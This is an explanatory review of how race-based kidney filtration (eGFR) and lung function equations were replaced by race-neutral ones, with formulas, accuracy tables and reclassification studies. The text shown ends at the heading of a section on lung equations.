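# Removing race from lung and kidney function equations: what changed in diagnosis, eligibility and clinical practice, and what it suggests for clinical AI

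## How race entered the two equations and why it was removed

Until the early 2020s, laboratories in the United States adjusted two common medical measurements, kidney filtration and lung capacity, by the patient's race. Kidney filtration is reported as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a laboratory calculates from a blood test, and the lung figures come from a breathing test called spirometry. Each adjustment made a Black patient look healthier than a White patient with the same test values. Between 2021 and 2023, the national bodies for kidney care, organ transplantation and lung medicine moved to equations that do not need the patient's race. These are called "race-neutral" or, often in the kidney literature, "race-free".

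### What the two tests measure

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area (mL/min/1.73 m²). To measure it directly, staff infuse a substance that the kidneys clear, such as iothalamate, and take timed blood and urine samples. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this as laborious, costly and often impractical. Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as filtration falls.

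Creatinine is an imperfect guide to kidney function because it also rises with muscle mass and a high-protein diet, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without changing filtration. Two people whose kidneys filter equally well can therefore have different creatinine levels. The estimating equations use age and sex, and formerly used race, as rough stand-ins for the causes of that difference. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood that rises as filtration falls, depends much less on muscle and diet, but creatinine remained the routine test.

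Clinicians use eGFR thresholds to make diagnoses and treatment decisions. A value below 60 for three months or more is one criterion for chronic kidney disease (CKD). Patients not yet on dialysis are usually referred for a transplant at an eGFR of about 20 (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Clinicians also use eGFR to set drug doses. If a new equation shifts a patient's eGFR by a few points, the patient can cross one of these thresholds without any change in their kidneys. Researchers call this reclassification.

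In spirometry, the patient breathes in fully and then blows out as hard and as long as possible. The total volume of air blown out is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume in the first second is the FEV1. Both are measured directly, in litres, but a tall young man normally has larger lungs than a short old woman. Clinicians therefore compare each result with the value that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and formerly of the same race.

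Clinicians compare measured and expected values in two ways. Percent predicted is the measured value divided by the expected value, times 100. The z-score is how many standard deviations the measured value is above or below the expected value, with the standard deviation reflecting how much healthy people vary. The lower limit of normal is the value that 95 percent of healthy people exceed, which corresponds to a z-score of −1.64. Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, used that cut-off to separate normal from abnormal results. Percent predicted is easier to understand, but a single percentage cut-off ignores how the width of the healthy range varies with age and sex. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, note that such cut-offs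 label too many women and older adults as abnormal.

Vyas, Zhao and colleagues point out that the label can affect how often a patient is screened, whether a surgeon will operate, and whether the patient qualifies for a job or insurance coverage.

### The kidney coefficient

Race entered routine kidney testing in 1999 with an equation published in *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine*. The equation was based on data from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control that had measured GFR directly in 1,628 people with kidney disease. The investigators applied stepwise regression, which selects the variables that best predict an outcome, to a random 1,070 of these patients and tested the result on the other 558. "Nonblack ethnicity" predicted a lower GFR independently of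 creatinine, age, sex and two other blood values, meaning that Black participants had a higher GFR, on average, than the other variables predicted. The original equation therefore multiplied its result by a race coefficient of 1.18 when the record listed the patient as Black.

As an explanation, they cited earlier studies in which "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". The equation itself did not include a measurement of muscle. Mohottige and colleagues judge the cited studies weak because they used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of assessing muscle. They also report that trial staff assigned participants' race, probably by looking at skin colour, and that the analysis counted Hispanic, Asian and "other" participants as White. About 12 percent of the participants were Black.

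Laboratories mostly used a shorter version with four variables. The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* page gives it in this form, with creatinine in mg/dL and age in years:

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the formula gives 54 if his record lists him as White and 65 if it lists him as Black. Only the first result is below the CKD threshold of 60.

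In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published CKD-EPI 2009, a successor to the MDRD equation. The group pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants to build the equation and sixteen more, with 3,896 participants, to test it. The new equation was more accurate than MDRD, mainly in people with an eGFR above 60, and it kept a race coefficient of 1.159. This meant that in the pooled data, measured GFR averaged 15.9 percent higher in Black participants than in other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. The group described age, sex and race as surrogates for factors other than filtration that affect creatinine, mainly muscle mass.

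According to Mohottige and colleagues, however, many of the Black participants came from the African American Study of Hypertension and Kidney Disease. That study enrolled people with high blood pressure and reduced kidney function but without diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease. Nearly half of its participants had an annual income below $15,000.

### The lung correction

Racial comparisons of lung capacity are much older than the kidney equations. Khazanchi and colleagues note that defenders of slavery cited measured differences in lung capacity to justify it. The modern correction grew out of the assessment of injured workers. The first American Medical Association (AMA) guide to occupational lung impairment, published in 1965, compared FEV1 and FVC with average values for a person's sex, age and height, and did not take race into account.

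A 1974 study by Rossiter and Weill helped to change that. They examined 244 men who had worked with asbestos and had no symptoms. Black and White men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise, which suggests that judging fitness for work does not require separate racial standards. Yet healthy Black men had lower average spirometry values than healthy White men. Rossiter and Weill attributed this gap to biological differences, such as chest size. They acknowledged that social or economic conditions might have contributed, but thought that "these factors may be unimportant" because the difference appeared so consistently.

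The second finding was put into practice. By 1984 the AMA guide included a fixed percentage adjustment for Black patients, and in 1986 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), the professional body for lung medicine, also recommended one. The "correction" generally lowered the expected value for a Black patient by 10 to 15 percent.

In the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of a class-action lawsuit over asbestos, arguing that they did not meet race-specific criteria for lung impairment. Its lawyers relied on guidelines from the American Thoracic Society and the American Medical Association. In March 1999, Judge Joseph Kaplan overruled his own earlier guidance and rejected the race-based limits, but the medical guidelines stayed the same for more than two decades.

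Researchers meanwhile replaced the flat percentage with equations fitted separately to each group. One widely used American set drew on 7,429 healthy non-smokers from a national health survey. *Reference Values for Spirometry in Moroccan Adults* reports that White participants in that set had higher average FEV1 and FVC than Black and Mexican American participants at all ages. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international collaboration, published GLI-2012, which became the standard race-specific equations. They used data from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no smoking and no respiratory symptoms. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the statistical method models the spread and shape of the healthy range as well as its centre, which makes a proper z-score possible. GLI-2012 had separate equations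 for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and used an average of the four for everyone else. Only 3,545 of the participants, fewer than 5 percent, were African American.

### Different mechanisms, the same direction

The race coefficient in the kidney equation changed the patient's own result. If a Black patient's creatinine, age and sex gave an eGFR of 55, CKD-EPI 2009 reported 64. The coefficient raised Black patients' results between about 52 and 60 above the CKD threshold, and those between about 17.3 and 20 above the transplant threshold.

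In the lung equation, race changed the expected value against which a patient's measurement is compared. Suppose a patient blows out 3.0 litres and the expected value is 4.0 litres, which puts the patient at 75 percent of predicted. A 15 percent race correction lowers the expected value to 3.4 litres, and the same breath becomes 88 percent of predicted. GLI-2012 adjusted for race more subtly, with a separate curve for each group, but it also lowered the value expected of a Black patient.

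Test results that make a patient look healthier can help as well as harm them. A higher eGFR delays a diagnosis of CKD or a transplant referral, but it also keeps a patient eligible for drugs that doctors withhold when kidney function is low. A higher percent predicted lung function can disqualify a worker from disability payments, but it can also help a patient qualify for surgery. Any change to the equations therefore helps some Black patients in one respect and may harm them in another, which is part of why the argument over removing race was difficult.

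### The dispute

The people who put race into the equations had observed real average differences. In the kidney studies, Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants at the same measured GFR, age and sex. An equation that omits this difference and is otherwise unchanged will, on average, underestimate the kidney function of Black patients who resemble those participants. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the coefficient made the test fair because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured GFR. Mohottige and colleagues report concerns that lower estimates might lead oncologists to give Black patients too little chemotherapy, and might also keep Black volunteers out of clinical trials or prevent Black patients from getting the diabetes drug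 metformin.

Critics replied that race is a social category and that the equations used it in place of causes nobody had measured. Muscle mass, diet and medication affect creatinine, but clinicians can't infer them from a person's race. The equations applied the full coefficient even to a frail Black patient, but not to a heavily muscled White patient. There was also no consistent rule for deciding who counted as Black, especially among patients who identify as multiracial. Critics also objected that the coefficient raised estimated kidney function for Black Americans, who develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans.

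If the race coefficient captured a trait that people of African descent share, it should work wherever they live. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in which the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and two European cohorts of people with African ancestry in whom the coefficient substantially overestimated kidney function. These findings count heavily against muscle mass, or any other fixed racial trait, as the general explanation. They do not show that the average difference in the American data was an error, and a defender could still argue that the coefficient improved the average estimate for Black Americans. The kidney dispute was therefore partly about whether average accuracy within a group is enough to justify using the group at all.

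The lung dispute was harder to settle by testing accuracy. An estimated GFR can be checked against a measured GFR, but spirometry already measures the lungs, and the two sides disagree about which values should count as normal. A single standard will label healthy people as sick if the lower average lung function in healthy Black people reflects harmless differences in build. But if it partly reflects polluted air, poverty or other harmful conditions, a race-specific standard treats the damage as normal.

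If the difference in average lung function between Black and White people were harmless, a Black patient should do better than a White patient with equally low lung function. In the research that Vyas and colleagues review, low lung function was associated with similar mortality regardless of race, and race-specific equations predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. These findings favour a common standard, but they do not show what causes the difference.

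### The decisions to remove race

Several American organisations began to reconsider the race coefficient in the kidney function equation in 2019, and medical students and trainees pressed for its removal. The main steps followed within four years.

- **August 2020.** Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in plain sight*, criticised race adjustment in clinical algorithms across medicine and warned that it could lead to diagnostic errors and delays in care. Darshali Vyas later led the 2025 lung study as well.
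- **September 2021.** A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology published its final report after ten months of work. It had identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021), it recommended CKD-EPI 2021, a refitted creatinine equation without race, and wider use of cystatin C to confirm results.
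- **July 2022.** The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for organ waiting lists in the United States, banned race-based eGFR calculations in decisions about kidney transplant candidates. The ban took effect on 27 July. A separate policy on credit for lost waiting time followed in January 2023.
- **April 2023.** The American Thoracic Society recommended replacing GLI-2012 with GLI Global, a single equation for everyone, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the statement.

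## Choosing a kidney equation without race and counting who is reclassified

Laboratories could remove race from the kidney equation in several ways. They could keep CKD-EPI 2009 and stop applying the race coefficient, as some American institutions had done before the national task force reported. They could adopt a refitted equation, with all of its numbers estimated again from the same data without race. They could measure cystatin C as well as creatinine, and in Europe they could also choose a creatinine equation developed mainly from European data. The American task force chose the refitted equation, CKD-EPI 2021, backed up by cystatin C. The choice affects patients of every race, because each option puts a different set of people below the thresholds for diagnosis and treatment.

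### The old and new formulas

CKD-EPI 2009 has this form, with creatinine in mg/dL and age in years:

eGFR = 141 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms give the curve two slopes. Only the min term affects the result when creatinine is below κ, and only the max term does when it is above κ, because the other term equals 1.

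CKD-EPI 2021 keeps this structure and the same values of κ. It drops the last factor and changes the other numbers slightly:

eGFR = 142 × min(creatinine/κ, 1)^α × max(creatinine/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

In this version α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

A 55-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Both equations divide this by 0.9, which gives 1.556. In the 2009 equation, 1.556^(−1.209) is 0.586 and 0.993^55 is 0.680, so his eGFR is 141 × 0.586 × 0.680, or about 56. If his record lists him as Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159, which raises it to 65. In the 2021 equation, the corresponding factors are 0.588 and 0.710, so his eGFR is 142 × 0.588 × 0.710, or about 59, whatever his race. The table shows the same calculation for a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL, a sign of severe kidney disease, and includes the result of deleting the race coefficient from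 the 2009 equation.

| Equation | Creatinine 1.4, Black man | Creatinine 1.4, other man | Creatinine 3.7, Black man | Creatinine 3.7, other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 65 | 56 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| CKD-EPI 2009, coefficient deleted | 56 | 56 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 59 | 59 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

At a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the new equation moves the Black man from above the CKD threshold of 60 to just below it. At 3.7 mg/dL, it moves him below the transplant threshold of 20. The other man is below the corresponding threshold at each creatinine level under both equations. The Black man's change in transplant eligibility depends on rounding. If the age factor in the 2009 formula has one more decimal place (0.9929), his old result is 19.99 instead of 20.1, and he already qualifies under the old equation.

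The 2021 equation raises eGFR for people who are not Black. For a 55-year-old White man with a creatinine of 1.35 mg/dL, eGFR rises from 59 to 62, so he no longer meets the eGFR criterion for CKD. At 3.4 mg/dL, it rises from 19.2 to 20.5, which is above the transplant threshold. The increase is larger in older people because the 2021 equation lowers eGFR slightly less for each year of age. For a man who is not Black and has a creatinine near 1 mg/dL, the increase is about 3 percent at age 30 and 7 percent at age 75.

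### How accurate each option is in each group

The CKD-EPI group compared the options using data from 4,050 people with a directly measured GFR. These data came from 12 studies and were separate from the data used to develop the equations. Only 579 of the people, or 14.3 percent, were Black. The two main statistics reported were bias, the median difference between estimated and measured GFR, and P30, the percentage of estimates within 30 percent of the measured value. A P30 of 80 to 90 percent is acceptable for many purposes, and 90 percent or more is preferable.

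| Equation | Bias, Black participants | Bias, other participants | P30, Black participants | P30, other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| CKD-EPI 2009, coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
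| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the race coefficient makes the estimates for Black patients too low by about 7 points and does not change the estimates for other patients. Refitting the equation without race halves that error but makes the estimates for other patients too high by about 4 points. The difference in bias between the two groups is 7.6 points with either approach.

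An equation without race must give the same result to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex, but in these data their measured GFR differed, on average, by race. No single result can therefore be right on average for both groups, and refitting the equation only moves the result closer to one group's average and further from the other's. The CKD-EPI group checked this by reweighting the data used to build the equation, varying the share of Black participants from none to all. This changed the bias within each group but not the difference in bias between them.

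Black participants made up 31.5 percent of the data behind the 2021 equation, compared with about 13 percent of American adults, which helps explain why the equation's errors are almost the same size for Black and non-Black patients. If the data had matched the population, the equation would have fitted non-Black patients more closely and underestimated kidney function in Black patients by more.

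The objection that the refit trades error in one group for error in another is correct for creatinine. The trade is a poor one by at least one measure, the difference in bias between the groups, which rose from 3.2 points with the race coefficient to 7.6 without it. The refit is therefore also worse by Williams's standard, that people with the same measured GFR should get the same treatment recommendation.

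Measured by P30, large errors were more common among Black participants than among others under the 2009 equation. Under the 2021 equation the rates were nearly equal, partly because accuracy fell among non-Black participants. But among Black participants, P30 is nearly the same for an equation that overestimates by 3.7 points as for one that underestimates by 7.1, and with only 579 people the differences are within the margin of error.

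Black Americans have a higher rate of kidney failure, so a clinician who worries most about late diagnosis has a reason to prefer slightly low estimates for Black patients. But the same worry is a reason against the refit for non-Black patients, whose estimates are now slightly high.

The exact size of these biases is less certain than it appears in the table. When the CKD-EPI group adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation no longer overestimated GFR in Black participants and instead underestimated it in everyone else. The difference between the groups stayed the same. A systematic review of American studies, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that average bias among Black participants ranged from an overestimate of 9.6 points to an underestimate of 12.3, the latter from the 2009 equation with the race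 coefficient deleted. Equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR in Black participants, which agrees with the CKD-EPI group's main result.

### What cystatin C adds

Different things besides filtration affect creatinine and cystatin C, so an error in either marker has less effect on an equation that uses both. The combined 2021 equation has almost no bias in Black participants and overestimates filtration by 2.9 points in others. The difference in bias between the groups is 3.0 points, about the same as with the creatinine equation that included race, and P30 is above 90 percent in both groups.

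Adding a second blood test, cystatin C, to creatinine roughly restores the consistency between groups that the race coefficient provided, and it makes the estimates more accurate for both groups. This is the best reply to the objection about trading errors. Cystatin C alone is nearly unbiased in both groups, but its P30 is no better than creatinine's because individual estimates scatter widely around the correct average.

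An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026), confirms that adding cystatin C improves accuracy, but it provides little evidence about race. The investigators measured GFR in 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease, using the clearance of injected iohexol. P30 was 88.0 percent for the 2021 creatinine equation and 94.9 percent for the 2021 equation that uses both markers. Only 60 participants were Black, and the investigators call for more research on Black and South Asian patients in England.

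Lamb and colleagues first measured cystatin C with an assay that gave values that were too high. They measured 106 samples again on another manufacturer's analyser and used the comparison to correct the rest. The correction raised the P30 of the cystatin C equation from 72.5 to 89.5 percent. That 17-point change is far larger than any difference between the race-based and race-neutral equations in the table above. A hospital that adds cystatin C without checking the assay's calibration could make its estimates worse.

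Cost is another obstacle. Lamb and colleagues put a cystatin C test at about £3.80 and a creatinine test at £0.43. Laboratories in east Kent run about 1.3 creatinine tests a year for every resident, so routinely running both tests would be expensive. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, does not currently recommend cystatin C equations, citing a lack of high-quality evidence.

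Using cystatin C only to confirm a low creatinine eGFR is cheaper, but it corrects only falsely low results. A Black patient whose eGFR is wrongly below 60 can have the second test and avoid a false diagnosis, while a White patient whose eGFR is wrongly above 60 may never have it because the first result looked normal.

### Why many European laboratories declined the 2021 equation

European laboratories had no race term to remove. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and Ortiz, 2025) reports that administrative databases in Europe often contain no data on race, and that laboratories there report CKD-EPI 2009 without the race coefficient. The American task force had rejected that option.

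For these laboratories, the 2021 equation would raise nearly every patient's result. In the CKD-EPI group's validation data, bias among non-Black participants rose from 0.5 to 3.9 points with the new equation, and P30 fell from 89.5 to 86.5 percent. Most European patients are White, so the new equation appeared less accurate for the majority. *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine continued to support the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients. The federation also recommended using cystatin C more often.

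The English measurements only partly support this position. Lamb and colleagues found a slightly higher P30 for the 2009 equation than for the 2021 equation, 90.2 against 88.0 percent, but the 2009 equation underestimated GFR by 2.5 points on average, while the 2021 equation had an average bias of zero. The study recruited people with an eGFR between 30 and 59, which tends to select patients whose estimates run low, so the bias result may not hold for the general population. The study does show that the 2021 equation does not overestimate kidney function in every mainly White group.

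The data also leave out Black Europeans, who are affected by the European policy. In the American validation data, the 2009 equation without its coefficient underestimated GFR in Black participants by 7.1 points. The error may be smaller in Europe, since studies of Europeans with African ancestry found that the coefficient overestimated their kidney function. Even so, a policy based on accuracy for the White majority needs evidence for Black Europeans.

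The main European alternative is the 2021 equation of the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It compares a patient's creatinine with a "Q value", the average creatinine in a reference population. *When equations disagree* (Preda, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) puts this average at 0.9 mg/dL in men and 0.7 in women. The equation adjusts for age only after 40, lowering the estimate with each additional year.

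Laboratories can choose Q values that suit their own population, which has helped researchers apply the equation outside Europe, including in Africa. Using a single pair of Q values for all patients is race-neutral. But if a laboratory used different values for Black and White patients in the same city, it would again need to know each patient's race, and the ratio between the values would work much like the old coefficient. In Sweden, where the law does not allow collecting data on ethnicity, *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* (Russel, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied values from a White Swedish population to everyone.

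Evidence on EKFC's accuracy is mixed. Villalvazo and colleagues cite research that found it had less bias and a higher P30 than either CKD-EPI creatinine equation. In the English cohort, its P30 was 89.4 percent, between those of the two CKD-EPI equations, and it underestimated GFR by 4.4 points on average. With cystatin C added, EKFC and both versions of CKD-EPI reached a P30 of 94.9 percent. Adding cystatin C improved accuracy in that cohort more than switching between creatinine equations did.

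KDIGO, which writes the international kidney guidelines, advised in 2024 that each region should choose a validated equation that suits its population and use it as widely as possible. European bodies have not clearly settled on one. Villalvazo and colleagues report that the laboratory federation recently supported a switch to EKFC. Preda and colleagues, writing two months later, say the federation and the European Renal Association see promise in EKFC but recommend waiting for more evidence.

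### Counting who is reclassified in the United States

Most studies of reclassification apply two equations to the same stored creatinine results and count the people who cross a threshold. This method shows how many diagnoses would change, but not which equation is right, because almost none of these people has a measured GFR. In the CKD-EPI group's validation data, the 2009 creatinine equation put 63.2 percent of Black participants and 68.5 percent of others in the correct GFR category. The 2021 equation did so for 61.8 and 66.7 percent. Both equations put about a third of participants in the wrong category, so reclassification does not necessarily move a person to the correct one.

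The CKD-EPI group based its national projection on 4,563 adults in a 1999–2002 health survey, scaled to the 2019 population. It counted people as having CKD if they had an eGFR below 60 or persistent albuminuria (too much of the protein albumin in the urine). Switching from the 2009 to the 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimated number of Black adults with CKD from 4.56 million to 5.18 million and lowered the estimate for other adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. About five people lost the diagnosis for each person who gained it.

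Deleting the race coefficient from the old equation instead would have added about 1.1 million Black adults to the CKD count and changed nothing for anyone else. Under the combined creatinine and cystatin C equation, 4.42 million Black adults would have been counted as having CKD, slightly fewer than under the old race-based creatinine equation. Much of the projected increase among Black adults therefore depends on using creatinine alone.

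A larger count comes from the US military's health system. In *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024) calculated eGFR with both equations for 1,502,607 adults (median age 40, 18.8 percent Black) tested between 2016 and 2019. They counted adults with CKD stages 3 to 5, which require an eGFR that stays below 60 for at least 90 days.

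The number of Black adults with CKD rose by 58.1 percent, from 4,147 to 6,556, while the number of other adults with CKD fell by 30.4 percent, from 27,596 to 19,213. These percentage changes are large because few people in this young population had CKD initially. The share of Black adults with CKD rose from 1.47 to 2.32 percent, and the share among other adults fell from 2.26 to 1.58 percent. The new equation removed about 6,000 more diagnoses than it added.

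Oliver and colleagues also found that 45.8 percent of Black adults who had CKD by at least one of the equations moved to a more advanced stage, while 44.0 percent of other adults with CKD moved to a milder one. The results were similar when they filled in missing race data statistically, which brought the total to 1,970,433 adults. Their method may have missed people with only one creatinine measurement, since it required persistently low estimated kidney function.

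CKD in this population was less common among Black adults than among others before the equation changed, and more common afterwards. The blood samples were the same, so a researcher comparing CKD rates before and after 2021 could mistake the effect of the new equation for a real change in health.

### What the European counts add

The HELIUS study in Amsterdam includes large groups with different African backgrounds, which allows a comparison that American data seldom provide. In *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,617 participants aged 18 to 70. They calculated eGFR using the 2009 equation, with and without the race coefficient, and the 2021 equation. The table shows how many participants had an eGFR below 60.

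| Origin and number of participants | 2009 with race coefficient | 2009 without it | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Surinamese (4,151) | 56 | 147 | 97 |
| Ghanaian (2,339) | 32 | 95 | 67 |
| Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan (15,127) | 176 | 176 | 125 |

Compared with the race-based equation, the 2021 equation nearly doubled the number of participants with a low eGFR among African Surinamese and more than doubled it among Ghanaians. But European laboratories generally left out the race coefficient. When a laboratory that did so switches to the 2021 equation, the number falls by about a third in both groups (second and third columns). Switching would therefore lead to more kidney diagnoses among Black patients in the United States and fewer in much of Europe.

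The change had little effect on the total number of people with CKD, because Huisman and colleagues also counted people with albuminuria, which was much more common than a low eGFR. Replacing the race-based equation raised the total from 452 to 480 among African Surinamese participants and from 267 to 295 among Ghanaian participants. Predicted cardiovascular risk was almost the same under both equations. The researchers conclude that the equations are clinically interchangeable.

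That conclusion may not apply to older patients. The average age was 44, only 28 percent of the people invited took part, and few participants had an eGFR near 60. Each person had only one measurement. The CKD totals also need some caution because under the 2009 equation they equal the number of people with albuminuria alone, even though some people with a low eGFR would normally have no albuminuria.

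Hospital patients are older and sicker, and the choice of equation affects more of them. Preda and colleagues recalculated eGFR for 135,630 creatinine results from 60,323 patients at a hospital in Târgu Mureș, Romania. When they replaced the 2009 equation with the 2021 one, up to 29 percent of patients no longer met the criteria for CKD. Among patients over 40 with stage 4 disease, an eGFR of 15 to 29, between 11 and 15 percent moved to a milder stage. Most samples came from the emergency department, where acute illness can raise creatinine temporarily, so these figures do not estimate how many people in Romania have CKD.

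Switching to EKFC has the opposite effect. Russel and colleagues studied 1,784,831 adults in Stockholm who had a creatinine test between 2006 and 2021. EKFC lowered the median eGFR by 4.9 points compared with the 2009 equation and raised the share of people with an eGFR below 60 from 4.5 to 6.2 percent. In Madrid, Villalvazo and colleagues found that EKFC raised this share from 9.6 to 13.4 percent among 216,637 adults tested in 2023. Those newly below the threshold had a median age of 79, and about two-thirds were women.

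The Stockholm study followed patients for a median of 10.9 years, which allows a partial test of whether the new categories identified people at risk. EKFC moved a net 1.9 percent of the people who later needed dialysis or a transplant to a worse eGFR category, compared with a net 11.2 percent of those who did not. Switching to EKFC therefore added many diagnoses but identified few more of the people whose kidneys later failed. Only 3,039 people needed dialysis or a transplant, and Russel and colleagues advise caution with this result.

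The Spanish and Swedish comparisons both start from the 2009 equation without its race coefficient, so neither tests the removal of race. They do show how sensitive kidney diagnoses are to small changes in a formula. A shift of about 5 points, well within the error of a creatinine estimate for one person, increased the number of people with moderate or severe CKD by more than a third in both cities.

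### Drug eligibility

A lower eGFR can rule out some drugs and justify prescribing others. Doctors usually withhold the diabetes drug metformin when eGFR is below 30. An eGFR below 60 but at least 20 can be a reason to prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, which protects the kidneys. In Stockholm, EKFC would have made 39.6 percent more people eligible for SGLT2 inhibitors on this criterion. It would also have ruled out metformin for 15.5 percent more people with diabetes and required a lower dose of the anticoagulant apixaban for 27.6 percent more people with an irregular heartbeat. These figures are based on thresholds alone, while doctors also consider a patient's other conditions and the likely benefit of the drug.

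In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues (2025) examined 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, DC, to see how many would lose access to metformin and similar drugs under the 2021 equation. Average eGFR fell from 81.8 to 75.0, but the share ineligible for metformin rose only from 8.02 to 8.36 percent, a difference of one person.

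The effect was small because few of these patients were near the threshold. The investigators also simulated 10,000 patients with similar body measurements and creatinine levels, and 196 of them, or about 2 percent, lost their eligibility for metformin. The simulation drew on data from the same clinic, so it cannot represent clinics with sicker patients. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues expect a larger effect among people with more severe kidney disease. They did not check whether doctors changed any prescriptions.

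They also tested an adjustment for body size. Standard eGFR assumes a body surface area of 1.73 m², but a larger person's kidneys usually clear more of a drug per minute. To estimate the patient's own clearance, a pharmacist multiplies the eGFR by the patient's surface area and divides by 1.73. The average surface area in the clinic was 2.0 m², so the adjustment raises a typical result by about 16 percent, almost exactly as much as the old race coefficient did. But it is based on the patient's measured height and weight, and it lowers the result for a small patient of any race. More patients were eligible for the drugs with this adjustment than under the unadjusted 2021 equation.

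### Drug dosing and the Cockcroft-Gault equation

Many American pharmacists set doses with the older Cockcroft-Gault equation rather than either CKD-EPI equation. It uses the patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine level to estimate how fast the body clears creatinine, and it has no race term. Where pharmacists relied on it, removing race from the laboratory's eGFR did not change the dose.

But Cockcroft-Gault is itself applied inconsistently. Pharmacists can enter a patient's actual weight, an "ideal" weight based on height, or a figure in between. In the Washington clinic, the average result was 93.1 mL/min with actual weight and 63.5 with ideal weight, a difference of almost 30 points, compared with about 7 for the change from CKD-EPI 2009 to 2021. Some pharmacists also round up creatinine levels that are below the normal range before calculating. In the National Kidney Foundation's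 *U.S. Pharmacy Organizations Endorse Transition from Cockcroft-Gault Estimated Creatinine Clearance* (2026), the organisations object that clear evidence refutes this practice and that the criteria for it vary widely.

On 1 June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move from Cockcroft-Gault to race-neutral eGFR, adjusted for body surface area, for medication decisions. The underlying consensus statement specifies CKD-EPI 2021 and notes that drug companies increasingly use eGFR when studying how the body processes a drug, so more dosing instructions now refer to it. The American College of Clinical Pharmacy, in *NKF Consensus Statement and Resources to Support the Transition from CG eCrCl*, describes race-free eGFR as "a preferred approach", which leaves room for exceptions. In July the National Kidney Foundation announced a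 national group of pharmacists, physicians, laboratory experts and software vendors to help health systems make the change.

The main arguments for replacing Cockcroft-Gault with CKD-EPI 2021 in drug dosing are accuracy and consistency. Cockcroft-Gault has no racial adjustment to remove, and the switch can change doses for patients of every race. It also means that CKD-EPI 2021's differences in error between racial groups can affect dosing. If the equation underestimates a Black patient's GFR, the patient may receive too little of a drug that the kidneys clear, and if it overestimates a White patient's GFR, the patient may receive too much.

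These errors matter most in chemotherapy, where the gap between an effective and a toxic dose can be narrow. *Moving From Cockcroft-Gault to eGFR Introduces New Dosing Challenges in Oncology* (McGovern, 2026) attributes the slow transition to older drug trials, inconsistent package inserts, gaps in education and the work of updating electronic order sets. The panel of pharmacists in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Chemotherapy Dosing With eGFR* (McGovern, 2026) recommends comparing the results of different equations, deciding doses with the rest of the care team and taking particular care with patients whose estimates are likely to be inaccurate.

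## Choosing a lung equation without race

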